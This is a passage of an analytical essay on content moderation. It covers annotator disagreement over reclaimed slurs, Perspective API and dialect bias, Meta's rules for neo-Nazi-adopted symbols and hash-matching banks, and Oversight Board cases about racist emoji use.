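More context would probably have settled some of these cases. In *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020) relabeled 100 comments from a satirical forum for transgender people after reading the commenters' histories and the full threads. Their annotators had labeled all 100 comments derogatory, and the researchers disagreed with 44 of those labels.

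Annotators in the Kurrek and colleagues study still agreed far more than those in the 2026 study, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 for comments containing the n-word. They had trained together for two days and had to say only how a slur was used. The annotators in the 2026 study had no training and also had to say whether a moderation system should act. Even after training, pairs of annotators in the earlier study disagreed on 68% of the comments that ended up in the reclaimed category, a higher share than in any other category.

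No amount of context would settle other disagreements, because two people can understand a post in exactly the same way and still want different things done about it. In the seven interviews for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, a trans person said they did not reclaim "faggot" because they saw it as a word for cisgender gay men. They considered themselves an outsider to the word, despite belonging to the LGBTQ community. Both interviewees who had labeled "bitch" first knew it mainly as a misogynistic insult and came across reclaimed uses later, through college and social media. One interviewee, discussing "faggot", said that "different people are just going to have a different emotional response".

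### The gap between annotators and Perspective API

The researchers compared the annotators' answers with Perspective API's score for how likely each text was to be an attack on someone's identity. For each slur and each assumption about the author, they calculated the average gap

gap = (1/*n*) Σ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|,

where *n* is the number of texts, *h*ᵢ is the share of annotators who would report text *i*, and *s*ᵢ is its score. Suppose a text scores 0.80, and two of six annotators would report it from an in-group author but five would report it from an outsider. It then adds |0.33 − 0.80| = 0.47 to the in-group sum and |0.83 − 0.80| = 0.03 to the out-group sum.

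For the n-word, the gap was 0.42 for in-group authors and 0.14 for outsiders. Perspective API receives only the text, so it gives the same score whoever the author is. Its scores for the n-word were much closer to annotators' judgments for outsiders, so a platform that relied on them would in effect treat every speaker, including Black users, as an outsider. One exclamation that someone had "DOUBLED DOWN", which used the n-word as a casual term for that person, scored 0.73 higher than the share of annotators who would report it from an in-group author.

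This interpretation holds only for the n-word. The study reports average gaps over all three slurs of 0.30 for in-group authors and 0.22 for out-group authors, and concludes that the classifier is generally better calibrated for the out-group. Without the n-word, the averages are about 0.25 and 0.26. For "bitch", the scores were slightly closer to the annotators' answers for in-group authors.

The formula also assumes that a score of 0.6 should mean that 60% of annotators would report the text. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of how researchers have used the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain that its scores do not correspond to annotator agreement, severity or any other real-world quantity. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built the service, normalized the scores against a dataset that was half toxic. With a different balance, all the scores might have been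 lower, and the n-word gap for in-group authors could have shrunk without the classifier getting any better at recognizing abuse.

Perspective API's small out-group gap for the n-word is weak evidence that it can distinguish an outsider's abuse from an outsider's harmless remark, because a program that gave every text the same score could do about as well. In the study, 54% of answers favored reporting outsiders and alpha was −0.06, so the share of annotators who would report a text must have had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across the 100 texts. A constant score of 0.54 would therefore have an out-group gap of at most 0.17, close to Perspective API's 0.14. By the same reasoning, a constant score of 0.24 would have an in-group gap of at most 0.24, far better than Perspective API's 0.42. The study does show that Perspective API scored the n-word high in every context, never below 0.40.

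Correlations are a better guide here because shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change them. They were lowest for "faggot", where the scores hardly followed the annotators' answers under either assumption, and highest for "bitch" with an in-group author.

The sample is also small. With six annotators, one person's answer changes *h*ᵢ by 0.17. The researchers recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people who work in AI, and they don't claim that the annotators represent their communities. This matters more for the gaps than for the finding that people disagree, since a more varied group would probably disagree at least as much. The paper mostly reports six annotators for "faggot" and nine for "bitch", but one passage reverses these numbers, probably by mistake, since the label totals match the first version.

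Nobody will be able to repeat the comparison after December 31, 2026, the service's last day according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Repeating it before then could give different results, because Jigsaw retrained the model over the years, without publishing version numbers. In one case that Hartmann and colleagues cite, researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, and 49% fewer counted as toxic.

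### African American English

High scores for the n-word are part of an older problem with how classifiers score African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, though many don't use it and some other people do. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that Perspective API gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday". Speakers of the dialect consider both sentences harmless.

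Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used Twitter datasets. One classifier wrongly labeled 46% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, but only 9% of those in English typical of white users. To find out whether the annotators were partly responsible, they had new annotators, about 75% of them white, label 1,351 tweets. Annotators who saw only the tweet judged that it could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers about tweets in African American English. The figure was 33.1% among annotators who were also told the tweet's dialect, and 30.1% among those instructed to consider the author's likely race. As in the 2026 study, information about the speaker changed how annotators labeled the same text.

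Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five datasets and ran them on tweets by people whose vocabulary resembled that of Black or white neighborhoods. The classifier trained on the largest dataset labeled 11.1% of the Black-aligned tweets and 6.1% of the white-aligned tweets hateful. Among tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "a", the usual reclaimed form, it labeled 91% and 93% hateful, respectively. But the word appeared 15 times as often in the Black-aligned tweets (2.25% of tweets, compared with 0.15%). These rates imply that tweets with the word account for about 1.9 points of the 5-point gap between the groups. The rest must come from other words and features of the dialect, or from real differences in how often people post abuse.

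Neither study could rule out real differences. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent labels for abuse or for the tweeters' race. Both used models that are now very old.

Evidence about newer systems is less direct. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 and reviewed a sample of their wrong flags by hand. Of the reasons they recorded for OpenAI's wrong flags, 7% involved dialect and 10% involved reclaimed slurs. For Google's, the figures were 1% and 0%. These are shares of the errors in two datasets, so they don't show how often a service wrongly flags a typical post in African American English. Dees (2025), in *Language, Identity, and Bias*, found that several classifiers did poorly on tweets in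 the dialect, but the newest of these, DistilBERT, dates from 2019.

Similar biases affect the models behind chatbots. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, which scores possible answers by how much people would like them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American English than for texts in mainstream white English. The reward models also often gave texts in the dialect lower scores. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) studied ten language models from several parts of the world. All ten associated African American English with more negative adjectives in a scenario about a roommate, and nine did in one about a neighbor.

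These results don't establish that current language models wrongly flag Black users more often, because a model can be biased against a dialect and still apply a hate speech rule correctly. But they are a good reason to test for this before using a model as a moderator. One test is to give a model the 100 texts containing the n-word, state the author's group, and see whether its decisions change as the annotators' did.

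### Majority vote

Most datasets give each post the label that most of its annotators chose, as MultiPRIDE did despite its low agreement in English. A platform has to either remove a post or leave it up, and a majority vote provides a clear answer. It also keeps one careless annotator from deciding the label.

When the majority vote decides the label, a vote of four to two produces the same label as a vote of six to zero, so the model learns to be as confident about a disputed post as about an obvious one. And if most annotators don't know the dialect or the community, their misunderstanding becomes the label. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) raises this concern and recommends asking annotators why they disagree, which can reveal that they interpreted a label differently. But such discussions are slow, and a confident annotator may talk others out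 of a legitimate minority view.

The rule for combining annotators' votes can also change a study's conclusions. In a separate comparison of in-group authors' texts containing the n-word, the distance between Perspective API and the annotators was 0.27 if one vote was enough to count a text as hateful and 0.74 if a majority was required.

### Labels from the in-group only

Members of a targeted group are more likely to recognize a song lyric, a joke or a reclaimed spelling, and they suffer most of the harm from both wrong removals and missed abuse. The experiment by Sap and colleagues supports using them as annotators, since its mostly white annotators called fewer tweets offensive when the instructions included information that Black annotators might have noticed unprompted.

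The low agreement in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* means that a platform can't treat a few members' answers as the community's. The study had no out-group annotators, so it can't show whether outsiders would do as well. They might agree with each other more while misunderstanding more posts. Shared values don't guarantee good labels either. One of the datasets that Davidson and colleagues tested had labels from feminist and anti-racism activists, and a classifier trained on it still labeled Black-aligned tweets sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

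### Predicting the distribution of views

A model can instead learn what share of annotators would report a post. If the share is *q* and the model predicts *p*, training can minimize

loss = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. For the text that two of six annotators would report from an in-group author and five from an outsider, the model would learn 0.33 for the first case and 0.83 for the second. Researchers call these targets soft labels. A related method, which *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) applies to sexism in Arabic dialects, trains a model with a separate output for each annotator, so that it can also learn which annotators tend to disagree.

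*Perspectives in Play* (2025) cites earlier work in which soft labels helped models detect stereotypes, misogyny and abusive language. According to *What Majority Labels Hide*, an earlier model that used annotators' characteristics improved hate speech detection, especially on posts that annotators disagreed about. A platform could use such models' predictions to handle posts according to how disputed they are, for instance by deleting posts that nearly everyone would report and sending those on which opinion is evenly split to a reviewer.

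Estimating the shares takes many annotators. If exactly half of a community would report a post, six randomly chosen members will split five to one or six to zero about 22% of the time, making the post look almost undisputed. The distribution also depends on whom the platform recruits, including their age, nationality and politics. The platform still has to choose a threshold, because a prediction that 30% of Black annotators would report a text doesn't determine whether 30% is enough.

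### Filters that users choose

Platforms can leave part of the decision to readers by letting them set how much of a certain kind of content they see. A reader who finds "bitch" hurtful in any context could hide it, while one who uses it with friends could continue to see it. This suits disagreements about standards because neither reader has to accept the other's. The author's identity also matters less, since the filter hides the post from some readers without removing it.

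The filters still depend on a classifier or a word list, which makes the usual mistakes. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* cites a user study in which a participant objected to a switch for hiding the n-word because it would also hide reclaimed uses by African Americans. If many readers turned on such a switch, Black users could lose much of their audience, and they would have no removal to appeal because no post had been deleted. Filters also leave the people targeted by abuse to avoid it themselves, and they do nothing about threats or illegal content, which a platform has to remove whatever its users prefer.

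A platform could combine these methods by asking a large and varied set of annotators from the targeted group whether they would report a text if a group member wrote it, and whether they would if an outsider did. It could train a model to predict the share who would report the text in each case, and automatically delete only texts that most would report even from a group member. It could send texts that annotators object to only from outsiders to reviewers who can see the conversation, and offer filters for the rest. This would spare many reclaimed uses without requiring the platform to guess who is Black or gay. But for the n-word, more than half of the answers favored reporting outsiders and only a quarter favored reporting group members, so much of the abuse from outsiders would stay up until a reviewer reached it.

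## The kolovrat and the Odal rune, old signs adopted by neo-Nazis

People who reclaim a slur belong to the group it targets. By contrast, the people who use runes and sun wheels harmlessly are mostly pagans, artists and historians, while these signs threaten Jews, migrants and others whom neo-Nazis hate. A platform that consulted only one of these two groups would probably write a rule that neglects the other.

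### Who uses the signs now

The Odal rune, also called Othala, is a letter of the runic alphabet, which people in many parts of Europe used before adopting the Latin one. Its name means inherited land. The Nazis made it part of an imagined "Aryan" past, and white supremacists in Europe and North America have used it ever since. Digital Rights Foundation's *New Cases Involve Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) recounts that in 2016 the National Socialist Movement, a US neo-Nazi group, replaced its swastika with the rune to look "more mainstream". The rune also appears in museums, linguistics books, fantasy art and the jewelry of modern pagans. Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) warns that banning such signs entirely could limit discussions of history, linguistics and art.

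The kolovrat, or "spinning wheel", is a type of swastika, usually with eight arms. It seems to be a recent emblem, though people often present it as an ancient Slavic sign. According to Digital Rights Foundation, Alexey Dobrovolsky, one of the founders of Russian neopaganism, popularized it in the early 1990s. He first gave the name to a four-armed swastika identical to the Nazi one, and openly said the two signs had the same meaning. The foundation took this history from Wikipedia, so it needs better support. If it is right, the kolovrat's pagan and neo-Nazi uses were mixed from the start. Many followers of Rodnovery, a revival of Slavic paganism, now use it as a religious sign. The movement often overlaps with ultranationalism, but Meta accepts that some pagans use the kolovrat without apparent extremist intent.

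The swastika has far more harmless users than either the kolovrat or the Odal rune. The word comes from the Sanskrit for well-being, and Hindus draw swastikas on doorways and in account books for good fortune. For Jains, the four arms stand for the four kinds of existence into which a soul can be reborn. Buddhists put the sign on statues and temples, and it marks temples on Japanese maps. The Nazi Party adopted it only in 1920.

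A model can learn that most Nazi swastikas are tilted and that many Hindu ones have a dot in each quarter. But the Nazis also used upright swastikas, and Asian ones can turn in either direction. Surrounding objects, such as an iron cross or a Diwali lamp, are therefore usually better evidence.

### Three Instagram posts

In November 2024, Meta referred three Instagram posts to the Oversight Board, all still online when selected. Meta removed two and left one up, and the Board upheld all three decisions on June 12, 2025. The Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* explains which cues decided each case.

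The clearest case was a set of selfies from October 2024. The woman in them wore an iron cross with a swastika on it and a T-shirt showing an AK-47 and the words "Defend Europe" in Fraktur, a Gothic typeface with Nazi associations. Her caption contained an Odal rune, the hashtag #DefendEurope, a rifle drawn in text symbols, a flexed bicep and some hearts. White supremacists and anti-migrant organizations with links to violence use "Defend Europe" as a slogan. The Board accepted that each of these cues might be permissible alone but found that together they explicitly glorified white supremacy. It considered them more directly connected to violence than the cues in its earlier case about South Africa's apartheid-era flag. The Board would probably have reached the same conclusion without the rune.

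The post that stayed up, from February 2024, showed an artist's pictures of a sword with an Odal rune twined around it. They also quoted Ernst Jünger, a nationalist German writer and soldier who criticized the Nazi Party, on the subject of blood and fate. The caption gave a selective early history of the rune, called it a symbol of "heritage, homeland, and family", and advertised prints. Meta and the Board found the description neutral and saw no reference to a hateful ideology. The sword could suggest violence, but the Board did not consider one such indicator enough.

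Digital Rights Foundation wanted Meta to remove this post too. The caption left out the rune's Nazi history, and such omissions can help make a sign respectable again. The post also had about 25,000 views, far more than the others. But a seller of rune prints has an ordinary commercial reason not to mention the Nazis, and a rule against leaving out that history would cover many harmless posts about jewelry.

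The Board split over an April 2016 post that showed a woman with a scarf over the lower half of her face. The scarf bore a kolovrat and the words "Slavic Army". The user expressed pride in being Slavic, called the kolovrat a symbol of "faith, war, peace, hate and love", and hoped their "people will wake up". Meta classed the post as a reference to white nationalism and took its Slavic pride as racist chauvinism. A majority of the Board went further and found that the post glorified white nationalism. They cited the reference to an army, the call to wake up and a line about following dreams "to the death", which they thought might urge followers toward violence.

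A minority disputed any automatic link between Slavic pride and white nationalism, because the phrase also has cultural and historical connotations. They did not think the post broke the rule and saw no direct risk of imminent violence. Even if the post was a problem, Meta could have stopped recommending it instead of deleting it.

The minority seem to have the better argument on the rule. Meta defines glorification mainly as defending or celebrating the violent or hateful acts of a designated entity, and the caption mentions no such act. The post had also received fewer than 100 views in more than eight years online, so removing it can't have prevented much harm. The majority's stronger point is that "Slavic Army" is an odd thing to write on a picture about religion.

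### How much a cue should count

The disagreement is partly about how much evidence each cue provides, which one can express with Bayes' rule:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × P(cue | hateful) / P(cue | harmless).

Suppose 10% of posts with an Odal rune are hateful, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a sword appears in 20% of the hateful posts and 10% of the harmless ones, seeing one doubles the odds and raises the probability only to 18%. If #DefendEurope appears in 30% of the hateful posts and 1% of the harmless ones, seeing the hashtag instead multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the probability to 77%. Fraktur lettering that is four times as common in hateful posts as in harmless ones would then raise it to 93%.

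The last step assumes that the cues are independent within each kind of post, but they often aren't. A heavy metal fan may like both runes and Gothic type, so counting them as separate pieces of evidence would make harmless fans look like neo-Nazis. A classifier trained on whole posts can learn such overlaps if its sample includes enough posts by heavy metal fans.

"Slavic pride" is weak evidence that someone who posts a kolovrat is a white nationalist, because pagans who see it as an ancestral sign are also likely to express pride in being Slavic. If the phrase is about as common in both groups' posts, it should hardly change the odds. "Slavic Army" probably should change them, but nobody has published counts for either phrase.

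The Board heard little from people who might know what the symbols meant. None of the three users sent a statement, and of the 100 public comments it received, 95 came from the United States and Canada and only one from Europe.

### Meta's three groups of symbols

A designated symbol is one that Meta has listed as standing for a banned organization or ideology. Meta told the Board that it sorts the symbols for its most serious category, which includes terrorist groups, hate groups and Nazism, into three sets. General reviewers and automated systems carry out ordinary moderation, which Meta calls moderation "at scale". In "escalation", specialists inside the company examine a post.

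| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of list | Very short | Much larger | Very short |
| Kind of symbol | Notorious stand-ins for a banned organization, which uses them heavily | Signs that people use mostly in connection with a banned organization or ideology | Signs with such a connection that are also common in harmless posts |
| Example from the 2025 decision | None given | Kolovrat | Odal rune |
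| Usual treatment | Violating | Violating, unless the context is allowed | Allowed, unless specialists find a hateful context |
| Posted without caption or context | Removed, with a strike if the symbol is the image's main focus | Removed without a strike | Removed without a strike |
| Audits as of June 2025 | No systematic audit | Continuous updates | No systematic audit |

In every group, if a user shares the symbol to glorify, support or represent a banned organization or ideology, Meta removes the post and gives the user a strike, which is a mark against their account.

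Meta groups the two signs differently, so someone who posts a kolovrat needs an allowed context, such as social and political discussion, while Meta usually leaves the Odal rune up. A devotional caption might not help a Slavic pagan much, because Meta's public rule, *Dangerous organisations and individuals*, allows news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, and praising a sacred sign is none of these. Under the rule, Meta can also remove "positive references" that don't glorify anyone's violence.

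Meta removes a post by default if the user's intention is unclear, and this rule is hardest on posts without captions. A jeweler's plain photo of an Odal pendant could count as an "unclear reference" to Nazism. That is hard to reconcile with the promise that specialists will judge the rune by its context, since the photo has no context to judge. The two policies are compatible if a photo without a caption also stays up until somebody escalates it, but neither Meta nor the Board explained whether it does. For a classifier, an empty caption is missing information and at best weak evidence of hatred, because many people post pictures without writing anything.

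Meta said that it had never completed a systematic audit of Group 1 or Group 3. Users could therefore still be getting strikes for posting a Group 1 sign that had lost its hateful meaning. If neo-Nazis had adopted a Group 3 sign, ordinary reviewers would still be leaving it up. Group 2 is updated continuously, which makes it less likely to miss new signs, but the updates may be mostly additions. In its reply to the Board in August 2025, Meta said it would assess whether "there is a clear process" for removing symbols from the list, which suggests that it had no established process.

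People outside Meta also cannot tell how often it wrongly removes these signs. The Board found that the company did not collect detailed enough data. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, but these are averages across all kinds of violation. If rune removals made up one in a thousand of Facebook's removals and half were wrong, they would lower its average by only about 0.04 percentage points.

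### How one wrong entry in a media bank multiplies

Meta removes some content through similarity matching, without a new judgment about context. This went wrong in an earlier Oversight Board case about a cartoon of the Colombian police. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a comment with a parody of the national police crest that showed three officers beating someone on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta removed it under its policy on dangerous organizations. Three people had seen it and nobody had reported it.

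The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how this happened. Reviewers flag an image they think breaks a rule, and for this policy two of them must agree before it enters a Media Matching Service bank. The system converts the image into a hash, a string of data that represents it, and compares it with the hashes of other images. When it finds a match, it can delete the post, add a warning screen or take no action, depending on how Meta has configured the bank. Some banks check only new uploads and others also scan old posts, which is how an old comment with three views could disappear.

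Meta had mistakenly put the cartoon in a bank for criminal organizations, so the system removed every copy it matched. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals. In this case, Meta rejected the user's appeal but changed the grounds for removal to its rule on violence and incitement. Meta did not let the Board publish the total number of removals.

A bank can do more harm than individual review without making more mistakes. Suppose 100 harmless images have 1,000 copies each, and reviewers misjudge harmless images 2% of the time. If they judge every copy separately, they wrongly remove about 2,000 posts, or about 20 copies of each image. If they judge each image once and bank those they consider violating, they also wrongly remove about 2,000 posts on average, but these are all the copies of two images. This is much worse for political cartoons, because removing all 1,000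 copies of a cartoon effectively bans it, whereas protesters can still share one that has lost 20.

Requiring two reviewers to agree should help. If their mistakes were independent, the error rate would drop from 2% to 0.04%. But two reviewers who have the same training and both know little about Colombian politics or Slavic paganism will often make the same mistake.

Errors are also easier to find when they are concentrated in one picture. When 98% of appeals over the same picture succeed, it is almost certainly in the wrong bank. Meta's system alerted its engineers around the time it removed the cartoon, but the picture was still in the bank a month later, when the Board asked about the case.

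Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in 2023, describes several improvements, including a "circuit breaker" that pauses enforcement against a cluster of images after a small number of successful appeals, if these make up a reasonable share of the total. Reviewers can also move harmless images to "ignore" banks so the system won't remove them again. Meta declined to publish its banks' error rates broken down by content policy because it said isolated figures would give an incomplete picture of a system with several stages, which is a reason to publish figures for the other stages too. The US digital rights organization CDT (2022) had already complained that Meta disclosed little about the bank.

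By the end of 2025, Meta had finished its guidance on spikes in matches. When a banked image produces a high volume of matches, the system pauses enforcement while reviewers look at the image again. If they miss their deadline, enforcement against that image stops permanently. This would have helped the Colombian cartoonist. It could also help neo-Nazis who flood the platform with a banned picture, because correct matches can also trigger the pause, and all the copies would stay up if reviewers missed their deadline. The published description doesn't mention an exception for such cases, and Meta shared the full guidance only with the Board, in confidence.

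### The Board's recommendations and Meta's reply

In the symbols decision, the Board asked Meta for a similar alarm that would go off when a designated symbol leads to many wrong removals. It also made three broader recommendations:

- Meta should base its decisions on evidence when it adds a symbol to the list or assigns it to a group. It should audit the whole list periodically, remove symbols that no longer meet published criteria, and check that the list covers hateful symbols from every part of the world.
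- It should publish an explanation of how it creates and enforces the list, including when it gives strikes.
- It should publish its internal definition of "references", which was broader than the public one.

Meta replied on August 11, 2025. It promised to clarify "references" and said it would assess whether the other recommendations were feasible. On the alarm, it pointed out that its existing system already flags banked content that matches many harmless posts.

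That system doesn't seem to do what the Board wanted. A bank stores particular pictures, and if a thousand pagans each photograph their own pendant, no two of the pictures need to match. A classifier or a team of moderators could wrongly remove them all without causing a spike in any bank. A steady stream of errors might not cause a spike either. To catch these mistakes, Meta would have to record which symbol led to each removal and compare successful appeals by symbol and region.

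Meta has moved slowly since then. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) introduced the company's next progress report on March 19, 2026. The report's appendix listed all four recommendations as still in progress, and Meta expected the work on adding and removing symbols to "take time". In late November 2026, Meta's public rule still did not fully define "references" or mention the three groups.

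Just Security's *Vague by Design* supports the Board's decision to uphold both removals but criticizes Meta's rule and parts of the Board's reasoning. The internal definition of "references" includes symbols and incidental depictions, so Meta could remove a historical photograph with a kolovrat in the background, and the user would have had no warning. The public rule also contradicts itself. One passage commits Meta to removing unclear references to hateful ideologies, another lets it choose whether to remove unclear references, and a third covers only "explicit" glorification, support and representation. Annotators following different passages would label the same post differently.

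The article also complains that the Board barely examined how extremists evade detection. For example, the name of the Ukrainian metal band M8l8th contains "88", a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler". This complaint is in tension with the call for more openness, since Meta refuses to publish its full list partly because people could use it to evade enforcement. Publishing the criteria and the audit results would carry less of that risk than publishing the list.

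### The inverted red triangle

The Odal rune's Nazi associations are decades old, but the inverted red triangle acquired a new meaning within months. Political prisoners in Nazi concentration camps had to wear it as a badge, and after the war survivors' associations and anti-fascist groups made it their emblem. In June 2020, Facebook took down Trump campaign ads that showed the triangle with a warning about antifa. The campaign called it an antifa symbol, while Facebook objected that the Nazis had used it to mark political prisoners.

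Since the war between Israel and Hamas began in October 2023, Hamas has used the triangle in its videos to mark people and vehicles it is about to attack. The triangle is also an ordinary emoji that people use to point at things.

Cohen Montemayor (2025), in *Policy Advisory Opinion 2025-02-13 Regarding New Cases Involving Symbols*, argued for removal on behalf of CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online. In one Hamas video, the triangle marks an Israeli civilian, Yonatan Deutch, just before a gunman kills him. Under another video of an attack, a user commented "bulls eye" and added a row of triangles. In June 2024, vandals put the triangle on the home of the Brooklyn Museum's Jewish director. A Jewish user who finds it under their photo has good reason to take it as a threat, and Meta bans support for Hamas in any case.

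Cohen Montemayor accepts that the triangle can also express support for Palestinians or just point something out, and asks Meta to consider context. But the submission also recommends that ordinary moderation remove any post that uses the triangle and relates to the war. This would include a journalist's explanation of the sign, a condemnation of the Deutch video, and a Palestinian's post about a destroyed street with a triangle pointing to the family home. Some of these people would be speaking about the deaths of relatives. A post's topic is a poor substitute for its context, because both harmful and harmless uses of the sign have become more common since the war began.

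CyberWell's narrower suggestions are more convincing. It proposes removing the triangle when it appears beside a banned group's name, and checking comments that contain it. A rule that relies on the name would still catch news reports, so Meta would have to keep its usual exceptions. To interpret a row of triangles in a comment, the classifier also needs the video or photo above it as input.

The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying “Antifa”* (2026) reports that Meta now treats the word "antifa" as a possible violation when it appears with a "threat signal", such as a picture of a weapon, military language, or a reference to historical violence, including wars. A group that called itself antifa and posted the anti-fascist triangle in memory of murdered camp prisoners could meet both conditions. Requiring a second signal protects harmless posts only if they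 rarely contain it, and a memorial to victims of the Nazis can hardly avoid mentioning violence.

The triangle fits best in the third of Meta's three groups, with specialists judging each disputed use. That would protect memorials and most political speech, but it would be slow. CyberWell says it used a channel for trusted organizations to report 60 posts, many of them videos that news accounts had taken from banned groups, and that Meta removed only 18. CyberWell chose the posts itself, and Meta may have considered some legitimate news, so these figures don't show Meta's error rate. Still, if reports from a specialist organization often fail, an ordinary user who finds triangles under a family photo can't count on a quick removal.

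## The monkey emoji, a harmless picture used as racist abuse

The monkey emoji, like the triangle emoji, is a standard picture on every phone, and most people who post it are joking or talking about monkeys. Racists also use it to compare Black people to monkeys. That comparison is much older than emojis, so a classifier's main problem is working out which of two established meanings a post has, sometimes from a single character, rather than keeping up with a new meaning.

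On February 10, 2026, the Oversight Board ruled on two posts that Meta's systems and reviewers had misjudged. The Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* traces both posts from first detection to removal.

### Two posts from May 2025

A Facebook user in Brazil posted a scene from the film *The Hangover*, dubbed in Portuguese, in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and mentioned boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji. None of these elements is racist alone. To recognize the post as racist, a viewer has to know that the two clubs compete for young Brazilian players, who are often Black, and that rival fans have compared some of them to monkeys.

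In Ireland, an Instagram user posted a video condemning teenagers who had shouted a racist slur at a Black woman in the street. Another user commented that they wanted the situation to "blow up" and looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with a crowd, which they represented with monkey emojis. Only someone who knows what the video is about can tell whom the comment targets.

| Stage | Brazilian video | Irish comment |
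|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Detected a possible violation, then judged the post acceptable | Detected a possible violation but could not confidently identify the language, so took no action |
| User reports | 12 people | 62 people |
| Response to the reports | No priority for human review | No priority for human review |
| Appeal by people who had reported it | Human review left it up | Human review left it up |
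| After the Board selected the case | Meta removed it in July 2025 | Meta removed it in July 2025 |

It is surprising that the system failed to identify the language of the Irish comment, which was in English. The Board doesn't explain the failure, though a comment full of emojis gives a language detector less text to work with. The system left the comment up because of this uncertainty, when it could have sent it to a person for review.

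The same emoji can target different groups in different languages. CyberWell (2025) told the Board that the monkey emoji often appears in antisemitic posts in Arabic, where it alludes to some interpretations of a Quranic verse, but rarely in antisemitic posts in English. Some users put the emoji in the middle of the Arabic word for "Israelis", which would also prevent a simple keyword list from matching the word. CyberWell gave examples but no counts.

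Meta blamed the human mistakes on ambiguous context, incomplete review, misapplied guidance on emojis, and problems with languages and tools. A faulty tool prevented proper translation and sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. Meta says it has fixed the routing, which probably matters more than fixing the translation. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) found that machine translation made every model it tested worse at detecting hateful memes, and a person reading a translation may miss some of the same context.

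Meta's written rules already covered this kind of abuse. Its public policy specifically bans comparing Black people to apes, and its internal guidance lists the monkey and banana emojis as possible signs of such a comparison.

### Why a ban and a blanket permission both fail

The Oversight Board also looked at the 150 public posts with the monkey emoji that drew the most engagement on Facebook and Instagram between October 2024 and October 2025. (The Board doesn't make clear whether it means 150 in total or 150 on each platform.) Most used the emoji with videos of monkeys, memes or lighthearted pranks. In discussions of Black people, some users posted it to dehumanize them, and others used it to point out or condemn racism. Some users who appeared to be Black applied it to themselves or used it humorously, much as people do with reclaimed slurs, but the Board could not verify who they were.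 Many of the posts about football were dehumanizing, and fewer discussed or condemned racism against players.

The Board published no counts for these categories, and the most popular posts are a poor sample of abuse. An insult under a player's photo may get only two likes and never appear among them. The share of racist uses could therefore be much higher in comments than in the posts the Board examined.

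A ban on the emoji would mostly delete harmless posts. If 2% of the posts containing it were racist, a ban would remove 49 acceptable posts for each racist one. The acceptable posts would include zoo videos and posts by Black players showing the abuse they had received. Racists could use the banana emoji instead.

Always allowing the emoji would give abusers a reliable way to avoid removal. The Board cites a 2020 study by the Professional Footballers' Association, the players' union in England and Wales, and the data company Signify. The study identified more than 3,000 explicitly abusive tweets to players. Of these, 56% were racist, and 29% of the racist tweets used emojis. A system that ignored emojis might have missed roughly 490 racist tweets.

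Under its stated policy, Meta doesn't treat any emoji as a violation in itself and tells reviewers to consider the image, caption, text overlays, main post and related comments. The main post matters most when a comment contains only emojis, as with the rows of triangles. In one of CyberWell's examples, a Jewish influencer posted a family photo for the Jewish New Year, and two users replied with rat and devil emojis.

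CyberWell recommends that Meta flag and remove posts that combine certain emojis and keywords. Like CyberWell's proposals for the triangle, this rule would need exceptions for people who condemn the abuse.

### Language models as a second opinion

Meta told the Board that since January 2025 it had made wider use of large language models as an extra layer of review alongside its older classifiers. The models recheck enforcement decisions, mainly for content that the system has already flagged for removal. Neither the Brazilian video nor the Irish comment reached a language model.

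This design can correct wrong removals but can't find missed abuse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are racist, and the classifier flags 80 posts, 50 of them racist. A language model then reviews the 80 and clears 20 of the 30 acceptable posts, along with 5 of the 50 racist ones. Wrong removals fall from 30 to 10, but missed abuse rises from 50 posts to 55. Even a perfect language model would leave it at 50, because it would never see the racist posts that the classifier had not flagged. In general,

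recall after review = recall before review × share of flagged abuse that the language model confirms.

The last term is at most 1, so a second opinion of this kind can only maintain or lower recall.

Meta told the Oversight Board that its classifiers prioritize removing only explicit violations, to avoid mistaken removals, and that this is particularly relevant to emojis. That priority makes sense if wrong removals are the main concern. User reports, which Meta has relied on more since January 2025, were supposed to catch what the classifiers missed. But reports from 74 people did not get either of these two posts removed.

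Meta could catch more abuse by also having the language model review posts that the classifier is unsure about and reported posts that no person has reviewed. The model would then review far more content, and any new flags would lead to some additional wrong removals. Starting with posts that dozens of people have reported would limit both problems.

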